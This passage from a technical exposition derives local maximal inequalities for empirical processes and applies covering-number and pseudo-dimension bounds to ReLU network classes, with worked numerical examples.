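R̂_n ≤ (12/√n) ‖F‖_n J(σ_n/‖F‖_n).

No function exceeds the envelope, so the ratio σ_n/‖F‖_n is at most 1. The mean of ‖F‖_n is at most ‖F‖ by Jensen's inequality. With the factor of 2 from symmetrisation,

E sup_f |(P_n − P) f| ≤ 24 J(1) ‖F‖/√n.

Apart from the explicit constant, this is Pollard's bound, which van der Vaart and Wellner (2010) take as their starting point in *A Local Maximal Inequality under Uniform Entropy*. It contains the size of the envelope but not the size of any function in the class.

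Pollard's bound loses nothing in order by using the envelope's root mean square, ‖F‖, when this is as small as the largest root mean square in the class. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], and consider the indicators of the intervals [0, t] with t ≤ 0.01. The largest indicator is the envelope, so both quantities equal 0.1 and Pollard's bound has order 0.1/√n. This order is correct. *Concentration inequalities and asymptotic results for ratio type empirical processes* (Giné and Koltchinskii, 2006) bounds the expected supremum for this class by 0.4/√n with a direct argument.

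Now take the earlier example of all intervals of length 0.01. Each indicator still has root mean square 0.1, but ‖F‖ = 1, so Pollard's bound is ten times larger than before. The supremum has grown much less, because there are 100 disjoint intervals of this length, each with an error of about 0.1/√n, and the largest of 100 such errors is only two or three times the typical one. For intervals of length 0.0001 the bound is even looser, because the typical error falls to 0.01/√n while the bound does not change.

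### Bringing in the variance

Suppose that F ≤ 1 and P f² ≤ σ² for every f in the class, with σ ≤ ‖F‖, and set δ = σ/‖F‖. For averages, the local maximal inequality of van der Vaart and Wellner is

E sup_f |(P_n − P) f| ≤ C [ J(δ)‖F‖/√n + J(δ)²/(δ²n) ],

where C is a universal constant. The first term is Pollard's bound with the integral stopped at δ instead of 1. If the entropy grows only logarithmically, J(δ) is roughly proportional to δ, and the first term is then roughly proportional to σ.

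An inequality of this form was already known for bracketing numbers, which count the pairs of functions l ≤ u needed for every f to lie between the two functions of some pair. Many statisticians thought this stronger form of control was necessary, and van der Vaart and Wellner describe their result as seemingly unexpected. Uniform entropy is often easier to work with, because it stays small when classes with small uniform entropy are combined through sums, products or Lipschitz functions.

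### The proof

The proof has to replace the random σ_n by something known. It has three steps.

**Averaging over samples.** The bound for a fixed sample equals 12/√n times h(σ_n², ‖F‖_n²), where

h(x, y) = √y J(√(x/y)).

If h is concave in the pair (x, y), Jensen's inequality allows both arguments to be replaced by their means, and

R_n ≤ (12/√n) ‖F‖ J(z), with z² = E σ_n²/‖F‖².

The function √y·J(√x/√y) is concave in (x, y). J is concave because it is the integral of a function that never increases, and so t·J(s/t) is concave in the pair (s, t). It also increases in both arguments. It increases in t because it equals s·J(u)/u with u = s/t, which falls as t grows, and J(u)/u is the average of the integrand over [0, u], which rises as u falls. Substituting the concave functions √x for s and √y for t therefore preserves concavity.

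This step is valid because the supremum over Q is inside the integral, which makes J concave. Van der Vaart and Wellner write it outside, which makes J a supremum of concave functions, and such a supremum need not be concave.

**Bounding the sample second moment.** For every f, P_n f² = P f² + (P_n − P) f², and therefore

E σ_n² ≤ σ² + E sup_f |(P_n − P) f²|.

The new supremum runs over the squares of the functions. Symmetrisation bounds it by twice the Rademacher complexity of the squares. Since |f| ≤ 1 and the slope of t² on [−1, 1] is at most 2, the contraction principle with absolute values bounds that complexity by 4R_n. The result is

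E σ_n² ≤ σ² + 8R_n,

an inequality that Giné and Koltchinskii attribute to Talagrand. So the second moment on the sample exceeds σ² by at most a multiple of the quantity that the proof set out to bound.

**Solving for R_n.** Together the two steps give

R_n ≤ (12/√n) ‖F‖ J(z), with z² ≤ δ² + 8R_n/‖F‖².

R_n now appears on both sides. Suppose first that 8R_n ≤ σ². Then z ≤ √2·δ, and since J(cδ) ≤ cJ(δ) for c ≥ 1,

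R_n ≤ 12√2 J(δ)‖F‖/√n.

Suppose instead that 8R_n > σ². Then z is at most z′ = 4√R_n/‖F‖, which is larger than δ. Because J(u)/u never increases, J(z′) ≤ z′J(δ)/δ, and

R_n ≤ (12/√n) · 4√R_n · J(δ)/δ.

Dividing by √R_n and squaring gives R_n ≤ 2304 J(δ)²/(δ²n). One of the two cases always holds, so R_n is at most the sum of the two bounds, and the expected supremum is at most twice that sum.

The second term of the inequality therefore comes entirely from the case where the functions are much larger on the sample than under P.

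### Envelopes that are only square-integrable

The condition F ≤ 1 excludes regression with normal noise, where the loss has no upper limit. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian Approximation of Suprema of Empirical Processes*, prove a version that requires only a finite second moment of the envelope. Let M be the largest of F(Z₁), …, F(Z_n). (In Bernstein's inequality the same letter stood for a fixed bound, but here M is random.) Write ‖M‖ = √(E M²). Then

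E sup_f |(P_n − P) f| ≤ C [ J(δ)‖F‖/√n + ‖M‖J(δ)²/(δ²n) ].

Only the middle step of the proof changes. The slope of t² on the range of the sampled values is now at most 2M, which is random. The contraction principle gives a product of M and the supremum of the signed averages, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates them at the cost of the supremum's second moment. The Hoffmann-Jørgensen inequality then bounds that second moment, using the fact that a supremum of sums of independent terms can have a second moment much larger than its squared mean only if single terms are large. In total,

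E σ_n² ≤ σ² + C‖M‖(R_n + ‖M‖/n),

and the case distinction works as before.

Van der Vaart and Wellner gave two results for unbounded envelopes. One requires more than four moments of F and usually leads to a suboptimal rate. The other requires exponential moments and loses only a logarithmic factor. The version of Chernozhukov and colleagues is simpler, and the tails affect it only through ‖M‖.

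How much that number costs depends on the envelope:

- If F ≤ U, then ‖M‖ ≤ U.
- If F behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, ‖M‖ grows like √(2 log n), which is about 4.8 at n = 100,000.
- If F has a finite q-th moment with q ≥ 2, then ‖M‖ ≤ n^(1/q) (P F^q)^(1/q).

For q = 2 the last bound is √n‖F‖, so the second term is no longer of smaller order in n than the first. The theorem still holds but has no advantage over Pollard's bound. Envelopes without a second moment need different tools.

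### The form for VC-type classes

A class is VC-type if N(ε‖F‖_Q, Q) ≤ (A/ε)^v for all Q and all ε ≤ 1, with constants A ≥ e and v ≥ 1. The integrand of J then grows so slowly near zero that the integral is at most a constant times δ multiplied by the integrand's value at δ. Chernozhukov and colleagues obtain

J(δ) ≤ 2√2 · δ √(v log(A/δ)).

Put this into the inequality and write Λ = log(A‖F‖/σ). The factor δ² in the denominator of the second term cancels, and the bound becomes

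E sup_f |(P_n − P) f| ≤ C [ √(vσ²Λ/n) + v‖M‖Λ/n ].

Giné and Koltchinskii proved the bounded form earlier. For F ≤ 1 their bound has order σ√(H/n) + H/n, where H bounds the entropy at radius σ/2 for every Q. It also covers classes whose entropy grows like a power ε^(−γ) with γ < 2. Their constant depends on the entropy function, whereas van der Vaart and Wellner's is universal. Van der Vaart and Wellner say that Giné and Koltchinskii's theorem and its proof suggested their own.

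### What the two terms measure

The first term matches the Gaussian limit up to a constant. For a fixed class and large n, √n(P_n − P) f is close to a normal variable with standard deviation at most σ. The class contains at most about (A‖F‖/σ)^v functions that differ from one another by about σ or more. The largest of N normal variables with standard deviation σ/√n is about σ√(2 log N/n), and setting N = (A‖F‖/σ)^v gives the first term up to a constant. The envelope appears in this term only inside the logarithm, in the ratio ‖F‖/σ.

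For indicators of sets, the square of that ratio is the probability of the union of all the sets divided by the largest probability of any one of them. Alexander introduced this quantity in the 1980s as the capacity function. It is 1 for the intervals [0, t] with t ≤ 0.01, and 100 for the intervals of length 0.01 in any position.

Giné and Koltchinskii suggest exploiting this when a class has small functions and a large envelope, by splitting the class into a few subclasses with small envelopes. The intervals of length 0.01 can be sorted into 99 groups by the position of their left end. All the intervals in a group lie within one interval of length 0.02, so the group's envelope has norm 0.14, and Pollard's bound for the group is nearly as good as for the intervals [0, t]. Taking the maximum over the 99 groups adds a term of order σ√(log 99/n), which is the source of the logarithm in the first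 term in this example.

The second term accounts for rare large values and does not shrink with σ. To see why, suppose the class consists of the indicators of all intervals of length 10⁻¹² and the sample is n = 100,000 uniform points. The first term is then about 2·10⁻⁸, ignoring constants. But some interval in the class contains a sample point, so its sample average is at least 1/n = 10⁻⁵, while its true mean is practically zero. The first term alone is therefore too small by a factor of several hundred, and this factor grows without limit as the intervals get shorter.

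The factor v in the second term is also necessary. For the class of unions of k very short intervals, v is proportional to k, and the supremum is at least about k/n because such a union can contain any k sample points.

### The crossover

The two terms are equal when

σ = ‖M‖√(vΛ/n).

Above this value the first term dominates, and the bound falls in proportion to σ as the variance of the functions decreases. Below it, reducing the variance further hardly changes the bound.

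The table uses v = 231, the parameter count of the running example, with an envelope of 1, n = 100,000 and Λ = 10. The crossover is at σ = 0.15. The table omits the universal constants, so it shows how the terms compare but is not a guarantee. For Pollard's bound it uses √(vΛ/n)‖F‖.

| σ | Pollard | first term | second term | sum of the two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.023 | 0.175 |
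| 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 0.152 | 0.0015 | 0.023 | 0.025 |

Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 makes the bound 4.6 times smaller, but reducing it further to 0.01 lowers the bound only from 0.038 to 0.025. For σ = 0.1, the first term becomes the larger one again once n exceeds 231,000.

The squared losses in the running example can reach 9, which makes the second term and the crossover 9 times larger, at 0.21 and σ = 1.4. If the centred losses have variance 0.25 (σ = 0.5), the first term is 0.08, so even with 100,000 data points the bound for this tiny network depends more on the largest possible loss than on the variance.

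Heavier tails raise the crossover further. If we know only that the envelope's fourth moment is 1, the bound on ‖M‖ is n^(1/4), about 18 at n = 100,000. The crossover is then at σ = 2.7, which no function in the class can reach because σ ≤ ‖F‖ ≤ 1. With Λ still 10, the first term can dominate only when n exceeds about 5 million.

### The size of the constants

The proof above, with the VC-type bound on J, gives a constant of 96 in the first term and about 37,000 in the second. At n = 100,000 and v = 231, the second term alone would be about 850, even though the functions never exceed 1. The second constant is so large because the last step of the proof squares the 12 in Dudley's integral. These constants don't affect the order of the bound, but a numerical guarantee needs a different method.

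Baraud (2014), in *Bounding the Expectation of the Supremum of an Empirical Process*, provides one for functions with values in [0, 1]. The condition is that, for every threshold u, the sets {f > u} form a VC class of dimension at most d. For averages the bound is

2√2 σ log(e/σ) √(Γ/n) + 8Γ/n, with Γ ≤ d log(2en/d).

The first term has a full logarithm of 1/σ instead of a square root, but every constant is explicit. With d = 231 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.52 at σ = 1, 0.27 at σ = 0.1 and 0.16 at σ = 0.01, all well below the trivial bound of 1. The second term accounts for 0.14 of the bound at σ = 0.01, and the bound cannot fall below 0.14 at this n however small σ is. The dimension of a real network class can be much larger than its parameter count, so these figures show the effect of the constants and do not apply to the network itself.

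Baraud's approach also avoids computing the envelope. Consider the class of nondecreasing functions f from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with P f² ≤ σ², where P is uniform. Such a function can be large only near the right end, so the envelope is small, with norm σ√(log(e/σ²)), and Giné and Koltchinskii use this to get a good bound. If the class also contains every horizontal shift of these functions, the envelope is 1 everywhere and that advantage disappears, while Baraud's bound at most doubles.

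### Entropy that grows like a power

When the entropy at radius ε‖F‖ is ε^(−γ) with γ < 2, J(δ) is of order δ^(1−γ/2). For an envelope equal to 1, the bound has order

σ^(1−γ/2)/√n + σ^(−γ)/n.

The second term now increases quickly as σ falls. Monotone functions with values in [0, 1] have γ = 1, and for this class Baraud derives the bound √(σ/n) + 1/(σn), up to a constant, from the theorem of Giné and Koltchinskii. At n = 100,000 the expression equals 0.0032 for σ = 1 and 0.010 for σ = 0.001, so the bound for the smaller class is about three times the bound for the larger class that contains it.

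This is an artefact of the formula and is easy to repair. Any number above the true second moments is a valid σ², so we can use a larger σ. The expression is smallest at σ = (4/n)^(1/3), about 0.034, where it equals 0.0009, and this value is also a valid bound for every smaller σ. Van der Vaart and Wellner have a separate lemma for very small σ, which stops the growth of the second term at radius 1/√n, independent of σ‖M‖. For monotone functions that lemma gives only order 1/√n, so choosing σ near the crossover is better.

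The crossover lies at σ of order n^(−1/(2+γ)), and the same radius solves the fixed-point equation that determines the excess risk. If γ ≥ 2, the integral needs a lower cut-off, as in Dudley's bound.

### Bounds that hold with high probability, and dependent data

The same two quantities control how far the supremum strays above its mean. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that if F has a finite q-th moment with q ≥ 2, then for every t ≥ 1 and α > 0, with probability above 1 − t^(−q/2),

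sup_f |(P_n − P) f| ≤ (1 + α) E sup_f |(P_n − P) f| + K [ (σ/√n + ‖M‖_q/n)√t + ‖M‖t/(αn) ].

Here ‖M‖_q is (E M^q)^(1/q) and K depends only on q. The dimension v does not appear in the bracket, so the richness of the class affects the mean of the supremum but not its spread around the mean. *Higher-order Yurinskii coupling* (2026) gives a tail bound that separates the mean from the spread in the same way. Its leading term depends on σ but not on the envelope. The bound allows observations with different distributions, provided the tails of the envelope fall at least as fast as exp(−t^r) for some r > 0.

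The inequality also extends to some dependent data. Chiang (2025), in *Maximal Inequalities for Separately Exchangeable Empirical Processes*, treats arrays such as ratings indexed by viewer and film, where entries that share a viewer or a film are dependent. Chiang divides the array into groups in which no two entries share an index, so the entries within a group are independent, and applies the Hoffmann-Jørgensen inequality to each group. The resulting bound has the same two terms as the bound of Chernozhukov and colleagues, except that n in the second term is the length of the array's shortest side.

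### Common mistakes

Using the range in place of σ still gives a valid bound, since the range is at least as large as σ, but the bound is looser. For functions with σ = 0.1, reading the table's σ = 1 row gives 0.175 instead of 0.038. A related mistake is to use the variance when the theorem requires the second moment P f². A loss that always lies close to 1 has a tiny variance but a second moment close to 1. Subtracting each function's mean first makes the two equal and at most doubles the norm of the envelope.

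The second term can be dropped, up to a constant factor, only when σ is above the crossover. For bounded functions, *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives the general condition that J(σ) is at most a constant times √n σ², with σ in place of the guide's δ. The guide also gives a bound for covers in the sup norm that has no second term once σ ≥ 1/√n, but the constant in that bound contains the entropy integral over all radii, which is of order √v for a class with v parameters. For the numbers in the table and σ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.023, the same as the second term it removes.

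A very small σ does not reduce the second term. For a VC-type class, that term rises slowly as σ falls, because σ is in the denominator inside Λ. The table held Λ at 10 throughout, but if Λ is 10 at σ = 1, it is 14.6 at σ = 0.01, which makes the second term 0.034 instead of 0.023.

**Mixing the scalings.** Van der Vaart and Wellner and Chernozhukov and colleagues state their theorems for √n(P_n − P), and Baraud works with sums. The two terms then look different:

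| quantity | first term | second term |
|---|---|---|
| sums, n(P_n − P) | √(nvσ²Λ) | v‖M‖Λ |
| √n(P_n − P) | √(vσ²Λ) | v‖M‖Λ/√n |
| averages, P_n − P | √(vσ²Λ/n) | v‖M‖Λ/n |

In the example, using the middle row's second term for averages gives 7.3 instead of 0.023. The radius in the entropy integral causes a similar problem. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* measures it in absolute units, so the integral stops at σ. Van der Vaart and Wellner measure it as a fraction of ‖F‖, so their integral stops at σ/‖F‖ and is multiplied by ‖F‖. The two conventions agree only when ‖F‖ = 1.

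## Counting parameters to measure a network class

So far, the bounds for the running example have used the number of parameters, v = 231, as a placeholder for the richness of the class. Two methods replace it with an entropy bound. If every weight is at most B in absolute value, rounding the weights to a grid gives a finite list of networks, with one close to each network in the class. This works for ReLU, tanh and any other activation that maps 0 to 0 and never moves two numbers further apart, and it gives a cover in the sup norm, which is valid for every sample. If the weights are unbounded but the network clips its output, the entropy can be bounded through the pseudo-dimension instead. That method needs a piecewise polynomial activation such as ReLU, and its covers hold at the n observed points or in root mean square, not in the sup norm.

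### What a small change in the weights does to the output

Take two networks with the same architecture and inputs in [0, 1]^d. Suppose that all weights and biases are at most B in absolute value, with B ≥ 1, and that no layer has more than W inputs, so d ≤ W. If corresponding weights differ by at most h, the outputs differ at every input by at most

L(W + 1)^L B^(L−1) h.

*Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) proves by induction over the layers that |y_k| ≤ (W + 1)^k B^k, where y_k is the list of numbers that layer k computes before the activation and |y_k| is its largest entry in absolute value. Each entry of y₁ is a sum of at most W products, each at most B, plus a bias, so |y₁| ≤ (W + 1)B. ReLU never increases an absolute value, so each further layer multiplies the bound by at most (W + 1)B.

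Now write A and b for the weights and biases of layer k in one network, and A′, b′ and y′_k for the other. Then

y_k − y′_k = (A − A′) ReLU(y_{k−1}) + (b − b′) + A′ [ReLU(y_{k−1}) − ReLU(y′_{k−1})].

The first two terms are the error that layer k introduces. Together they are at most Wh(W + 1)^(k−1) B^(k−1) + h, which is at most (W + 1)^k B^(k−1) h. The last term is the error inherited from earlier layers, at most WB|y_{k−1} − y′_{k−1}|. If the inherited difference is at most (k − 1)(W + 1)^(k−1) B^(k−2) h, the last term is at most (k − 1)(W + 1)^k B^(k−1) h, and the sum of all three terms is at most k(W + 1)^k B^(k−1) h. For k = 1 there is no inherited error, and the bound is (W + 1)h. Setting k = L completes the proof.

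In the running example, the factor in front of h is 3·11³ = 3,993. The recursion gives 3,321 if we use the actual numbers instead of rounding up at each step. The difference hardly matters because the factor ends up inside a logarithm.

### Rounding the weights to a grid

To cover the class at radius ε, choose h so that the bound above equals ε, and round every weight toward zero to a multiple of h. Each weight moves by at most h and stays in [−B, B], so the rounded network belongs to the class and lies within ε of the original. A weight has at most 2B/h + 1 possible rounded values, and there are S weights, so

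H(ε) ≤ S log(2L(W + 1)^L B^L/ε + 1).

For ε = 0.1 the running example has h = 0.000025, and each weight has 79,861 possible values. The natural logarithm of 79,861 is 11.3, so the 231 weights give an entropy of about 2,600 nats. Rounding each weight to the nearest of 39,930 evenly spaced values lowers the entropy to about 2,450 nats. Clipping the output to [−1, 1] never moves two outputs further apart, so the same numbers hold for the clipped networks.

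The weight bound B has to be fixed before training, but a generous choice adds little to the grid bound. Allowing weights up to 10 instead of 1 adds 231·3·log 10, about 1,600 nats. The precision of the stored weights matters even less. The logarithm of the earlier count of all 32-bit networks was 5,124, and the grid bound is smaller than that at any radius ε above about two millionths.

Replacing the placeholder with the true entropy makes the bound from a single cover worse. At n = 10,000, the best radius is about 0.03 and gives a complexity of 0.79 instead of 0.47. The bound drops below the trivial value of 1 only when n is above about 6,100, or 26 data points per parameter.

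### The general formula and its constants

Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, turn the grid argument into a formula for all networks with at most L layers and width at most W, where the width includes the input dimension. For ε < 1/2,

log N(ε) ≤ 30 W²L log((W + 1)^L B^L/ε).

Ou and Bölcskei use base-2 logarithms, but since one appears on each side, the formula also holds with natural logarithms and the same constant. For the running example the right side is 30·300·9.5, about 85,500 nats (123,300 bits), which is 33 times the direct count. The proof allows 5W²L = 1,500 parameters where the network has 231, because it must cover every smaller architecture. It then bounds the logarithm of the grid size by six times a simpler logarithm. Ou and Bölcskei use the formula to study how entropy scales. For a specific network,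 the direct count is easy and much smaller.

They also prove a lower bound of the same form, the first explicit one for such networks. It requires W and L to be at least 60, which excludes the running example, and its constant is 1/92,160,000, compared with 30 in the upper bound. For the smallest networks it covers, with W = L = 60 and B = 1, the upper bound at ε = 0.1 is 1.6 billion nats and the lower bound is 0.58. The two bounds therefore show how the entropy grows with W, L, B and 1/ε, but they barely constrain its value.

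The proof of the lower bound uses only one input variable. Half of the layers build a piecewise linear function with on the order of W²L breakpoints, whose heights can be chosen freely. The other half multiply the output by a factor that grows exponentially with depth, so each height ranges over a very long interval and can take a huge number of values more than ε apart.

### Why depth enters twice

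For a network of constant width, the number of parameters is proportional to L. The cost of each parameter also grows in proportion to L, because an error in an early weight can grow by a factor of up to (W + 1)B at each later layer, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Here is the grid bound for the running example with more layers, still at ε = 0.1:

| layers L | parameters S | nats per parameter | entropy bound |
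|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 231 | 11.3 | 2,600 |
| 6 | 561 | 19.2 | 10,800 |
| 12 | 1,221 | 34.3 | 41,800 |
| 24 | 2,541 | 63.7 | 161,900 |

Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the entropy.

Two other results in Ou and Bölcskei show that the entropy bound needs the square of the depth for clipped networks as well. The lower bound does not apply to them directly, because it relies on very large outputs, which clipping removes. The functions on [0, 1] with values in [−1, 1] and slope at most 1 have entropy of at least order 1/ε at radius ε. Networks with weights at most 1 approximate all of these functions to within a constant times 1/(W²L² log W), provided that W and L are above some absolute constant. Clipping cannot make these approximations worse, because the target functions already lie in [−1, 1]. A cover of the clipped networks at that radius is therefore also a cover of the target functions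 at twice the radius, so the clipped networks have entropy of at least order W²L² log W at that radius.

### Weights without a bound

If the weights are unbounded, the grid is infinite, and the sup-norm covering number is infinite even when the output is clipped. For example, a clipped ReLU network can be a steep ramp that rises from −1 to 1 near a threshold t. For any two different thresholds, sufficiently steep ramps differ by 2 at some input between the thresholds, so no finite collection of small balls covers all the ramps. Only a distance computed on the sample or averaged over a distribution can give a finite covering number.

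The pseudo-dimension of a class is the largest m for which there are m inputs x_i and m thresholds t_i such that, for each of the 2^m ways of labelling the inputs "above" or "below", some function f in the class has f(x_i) > t_i exactly when x_i is labelled "above". Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) prove in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the pseudo-dimension of ReLU networks is at most of order S L log S.

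Their proof treats the parameters as variables and keeps m inputs fixed. It uses a result known as Warren's lemma: m polynomials of degree at most D in s ≤ m variables have at most 2(2emD/s)^s different sign patterns. The numbers entering the first hidden layer are linear in the parameters. Their signs divide the parameter space into regions, and within a region every unit of that layer is either on or off at each input. The numbers entering the next layer are then polynomials of degree at most 2, whose signs divide each region further, and so on. At layer i the degree is at most i. If layer i has k_i units, and layers 1 to i together have S_i parameters, the number of patterns at the output is at most the product over all layers of

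2(2e m i k_i/S_i)^(S_i).

If a class realises all 2^m labellings, this product must be at least 2^m. Solving for m gives an upper bound of order (S₁ + … + S_L) log S, and the sum in brackets is at most SL.

The factor L comes from counting early parameters again at every later layer. In the running example these counts sum to 110 + 220 + 231 = 561, and the explicit version of the theorem bounds the pseudo-dimension by 6,393. The repeated counting disappears if each unit outputs only 0 or 1, because later layers then depend on earlier weights only through a pattern of zeros and ones. The bound is then of order S log S at any depth.

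For ReLU networks, the factor L is necessary. Whenever S > CL > C² for some constant C, Bartlett and colleagues construct a network with at most S parameters and L layers whose VC dimension is at least SL log(S/L)/C. On the order of S weights each store a string of order L log(S/L) binary digits. The input selects one weight and one position in its string, and the network outputs the digit there. Since the digits can be chosen freely, the network can realise every labelling of these inputs. Their method for extracting digits from a string of length m uses weights as large as 2^(m+2), so it does not work at this depth if all weights are at most 1.

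### From the pseudo-dimension to a cover

Clipping the outputs to [−1, 1] does not raise the pseudo-dimension. For a threshold t in [−1, 1), a clipped output exceeds t exactly when the original output does. For any other threshold, either every clipped function exceeds it at every input or none does. So if the clipped class shatters a set of inputs with some choice of thresholds, the original class shatters it with the same thresholds.

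Let v be an integer that is at least 1 and at least the pseudo-dimension. For functions with values in [−1, 1] and n ≥ v, Jiao and colleagues quote the bound

H(ε) ≤ v log(4en/(εv)),

due to Anthony and Bartlett, where the distance is the largest difference at the n sample points. For the running example with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, taking v = 6,393 gives about 32,800 nats.

That is worse than a bound that uses no information about the network. Each of the n values lies in [−1, 1], and ⌈1/ε⌉ intervals of half-length ε cover that range, so the entropy on the sample is at most n log⌈1/ε⌉. At n = 10,000 this is 23,000 nats. The pseudo-dimension bound is smaller than this only when n exceeds about 15,500, and it never falls below the 2,600 nats from the grid. The formula does not apply when n is below the pseudo-dimension, and *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025)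 treats that case separately.

The dependence on n is avoidable if the distance is a root mean square. Ou and Bölcskei show that for clipped ReLU networks with unlimited weights and W, L ≥ 2,

log N(ε) ≤ C W²L² log(WL) log(1/ε)

for ε < 1/2, in the L2 norm of any distribution P. The proof uses a theorem of Mendelson and Vershynin and a variant of the pseudo-dimension in which the functions have to clear the thresholds by a margin. Because P is arbitrary, clipped ReLU networks are a VC-type class with v of order W²L² log(WL), so the bounds that combine the envelope with the variance apply to them. The constant C has no stated value.

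For large networks the two methods therefore give similar orders, and the choice depends on whether the weights have a known bound. If they do, the grid gives explicit numbers that can be much smaller. Otherwise, only the pseudo-dimension is available, and it requires a suitable activation. For tanh networks, Jiao and colleagues use the grid.

### Parameters that do not change the function

Both methods count parameters, but different parameter values can describe the same function. Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a number c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged, because the unit's output becomes c times as large and the outgoing weights cancel the factor. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, also leaves the function unchanged.

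Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, use both facts. Let K be the number of hidden units. (They write H, which here stands for the entropy.) Rescaling every unit moves the parameters onto a face of the cube [−B, B]^S on which one coordinate per unit is fixed, so only S − K coordinates need a grid. Reordering the units sorts the grid points into groups that represent the same function, and the cover needs one point from each group. If all hidden layers have width W, inputs lie in [0, 1]^d and ε ≤ 2B, their bound is

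H(ε) ≤ (S − K) log(12L(2B)^(L+1) d W^(L−1)/ε) − (L − 1) log(W!).

The running example has 20 hidden units, so the exponent falls from 231 to 211. There are 10!·10! reorderings, about 13 trillion, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 30.

The exponent is the best possible. For every fixed architecture whose hidden layers have at least two units, Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the covering number of order ε^(−(S−K)). They also prove that no other sufficiently smooth transformation of the whole parameter space leaves every network's function unchanged. To check the count numerically, they computed the derivatives of the output with respect to every parameter at many inputs and counted the independent directions these derivatives span. For fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, the count was always S − K, where K excludes the output channels of residual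 blocks because these cannot be rescaled separately. For example, a fully connected network with 2,817 parameters and 112 hidden units had 2,705 independent directions. With an activation that clips at both −1 and 1, rescaling changes the function, and the count was S when inputs reached both clipping points.

The numerical gain is small, and for the running example at ε = 0.1 the formula does worse than the direct count, giving about 3,250 nats instead of 2,600. This is because the constant inside the logarithm rises from 7,986 to 576,000, and the smaller exponent only compensates when ε is below about 10⁻¹⁵. Even if the constant had stayed the same, removing 20 of the 231 parameters would have reduced the bound by only 9%, and dividing by the reorderings by another 1%.

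Larger networks have far more symmetries, but the savings are much smaller after taking the logarithm of the covering number. Deng and colleagues give the example of a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Reordering divides the covering number by 128!, about 10^215, and at ε = 0.01 the smaller exponent contributes another factor of 10^256. Together these reduce the logarithm by about 1,090 nats. If the network has 10 inputs, it has 1,537 parameters and the direct count gives about 24,000 nats, so the saving is less than 5%. In a deep network of constant width W, rescaling removes about 1/(W + 1) of the parameters, or 0.1% at width 1,000. This share is largest for shallow networks with few inputs, where it can reach almost a third.

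Replacing S with S − K does not change the rate in n, because each only multiplies the logarithm. Bounds proportional to the entropy shrink by the same percentage as the entropy, and bounds proportional to its square root shrink by about half that percentage.

### Sparse networks

Suppose at most s of the S weights are nonzero, but their positions are not fixed in advance. A cover must then account for the possible positions as well as the values. There are "S choose s" sets of positions, and the logarithm of that number is at most s log(eS/s), usually much less than the values contribute. If at most 50 weights of the running example are nonzero, the values contribute 564 nats at ε = 0.1 and the positions 118. The total of about 680 is roughly a quarter of the entropy of the full class.

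Ou and Bölcskei prove the general version, in which min(s, W²L) replaces W²L in front of the logarithm. The factor (W + 1)^L stays inside the logarithm, so each weight in a sparse network still adds more to the entropy bound as depth grows. Their lower bound has the same form but with a smaller width in the logarithm when s is small, and it requires s to be at least a constant times d²L. The reduction applies only if the class itself consists of sparse networks. If training searches the full class and most of the resulting weights are small, the entropy of that class is unchanged.

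### When there are more parameters than data

Counting parameters stops being useful once the resulting entropy reaches n log⌈1/ε⌉, a bound that needs no information about the network. With that entropy, the single-cover bound is ε + √(2 log⌈1/ε⌉), which is at least 1 for every ε and so no better than the trivial bound on the complexity. Each weight adds at least log⌈1/ε⌉ to the grid's entropy, so the total is at least as large as n log⌈1/ε⌉ once S ≥ n. Removing one parameter per hidden unit doesn't help unless S is already close to n. The bound becomes vacuous well before S reaches n because each weight adds 10 or more nats, as the 26 data points per parameter in the running example show.

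A sharper count would not help either when the weights are unlimited. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of n units can fit any n values at n distinct inputs, because the inputs all have different positions along some direction and each hidden unit can add one change of slope along it. The network can therefore match every pattern of signs, so after clipping to [−1, 1] its empirical Rademacher complexity on these inputs is exactly 1. This means that no bound that depends only on the architecture can be informative for this network, which has n(d + 2) + 1 parameters, far more than n. Limiting the total size of the weights excludes most of these functions, and the resulting bounds need not depend on the number of parameters.

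## Bounding the weight norms instead of counting parameters

If every input has Euclidean norm at most R, the linear functions x ↦ w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ κ have Rademacher complexity at most κR/√n, however many coordinates x has. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, study when neural networks have a similar bound that depends on the norms of the weight matrices but not on the number of parameters. If those norms stay bounded, such a bound can remain informative however wide the network is, even with far more parameters than data points.

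In this section each input has an extra coordinate equal to 1, so a bias counts as one more weight. In the running example R is then √11, about 3.3.

### One hidden layer

Take g(x) = Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j·x) with any number of units, and limit the path norm Σ_j |a_j|‖w_j‖ to κ. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for c > 0, we can write each unit as a_j‖w_j‖ ReLU(u_j·x) with ‖u_j‖ = 1. For any signs,

Σ_i s_i g(X_i) = Σ_j a_j‖w_j‖ Σ_i s_i ReLU(u_j·X_i) ≤ κ sup_{‖u‖≤1} |Σ_i s_i ReLU(u·X_i)|.

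A weighted sum with total weight κ is at most κ times its largest unweighted term, and a network attains this bound by putting all its weight on one unit. So the supremum over networks of every width reduces to a supremum over a single unit.

To remove the absolute value, note that u = 0 makes the signed sum zero. The supremum of the sum and the supremum of its negative are therefore both at least zero, and their total is at least the supremum of the absolute value. Both have the same distribution, which gives a factor of 2. The contraction principle then removes the ReLU, and the supremum of u·Σ_i s_i X_i over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 is the length of the vector Σ_i s_i X_i. Its mean square is Σ_i ‖X_i‖², because the cross terms s_i s_k average to zero. Hence

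R̂_n ≤ 2κR/√n.

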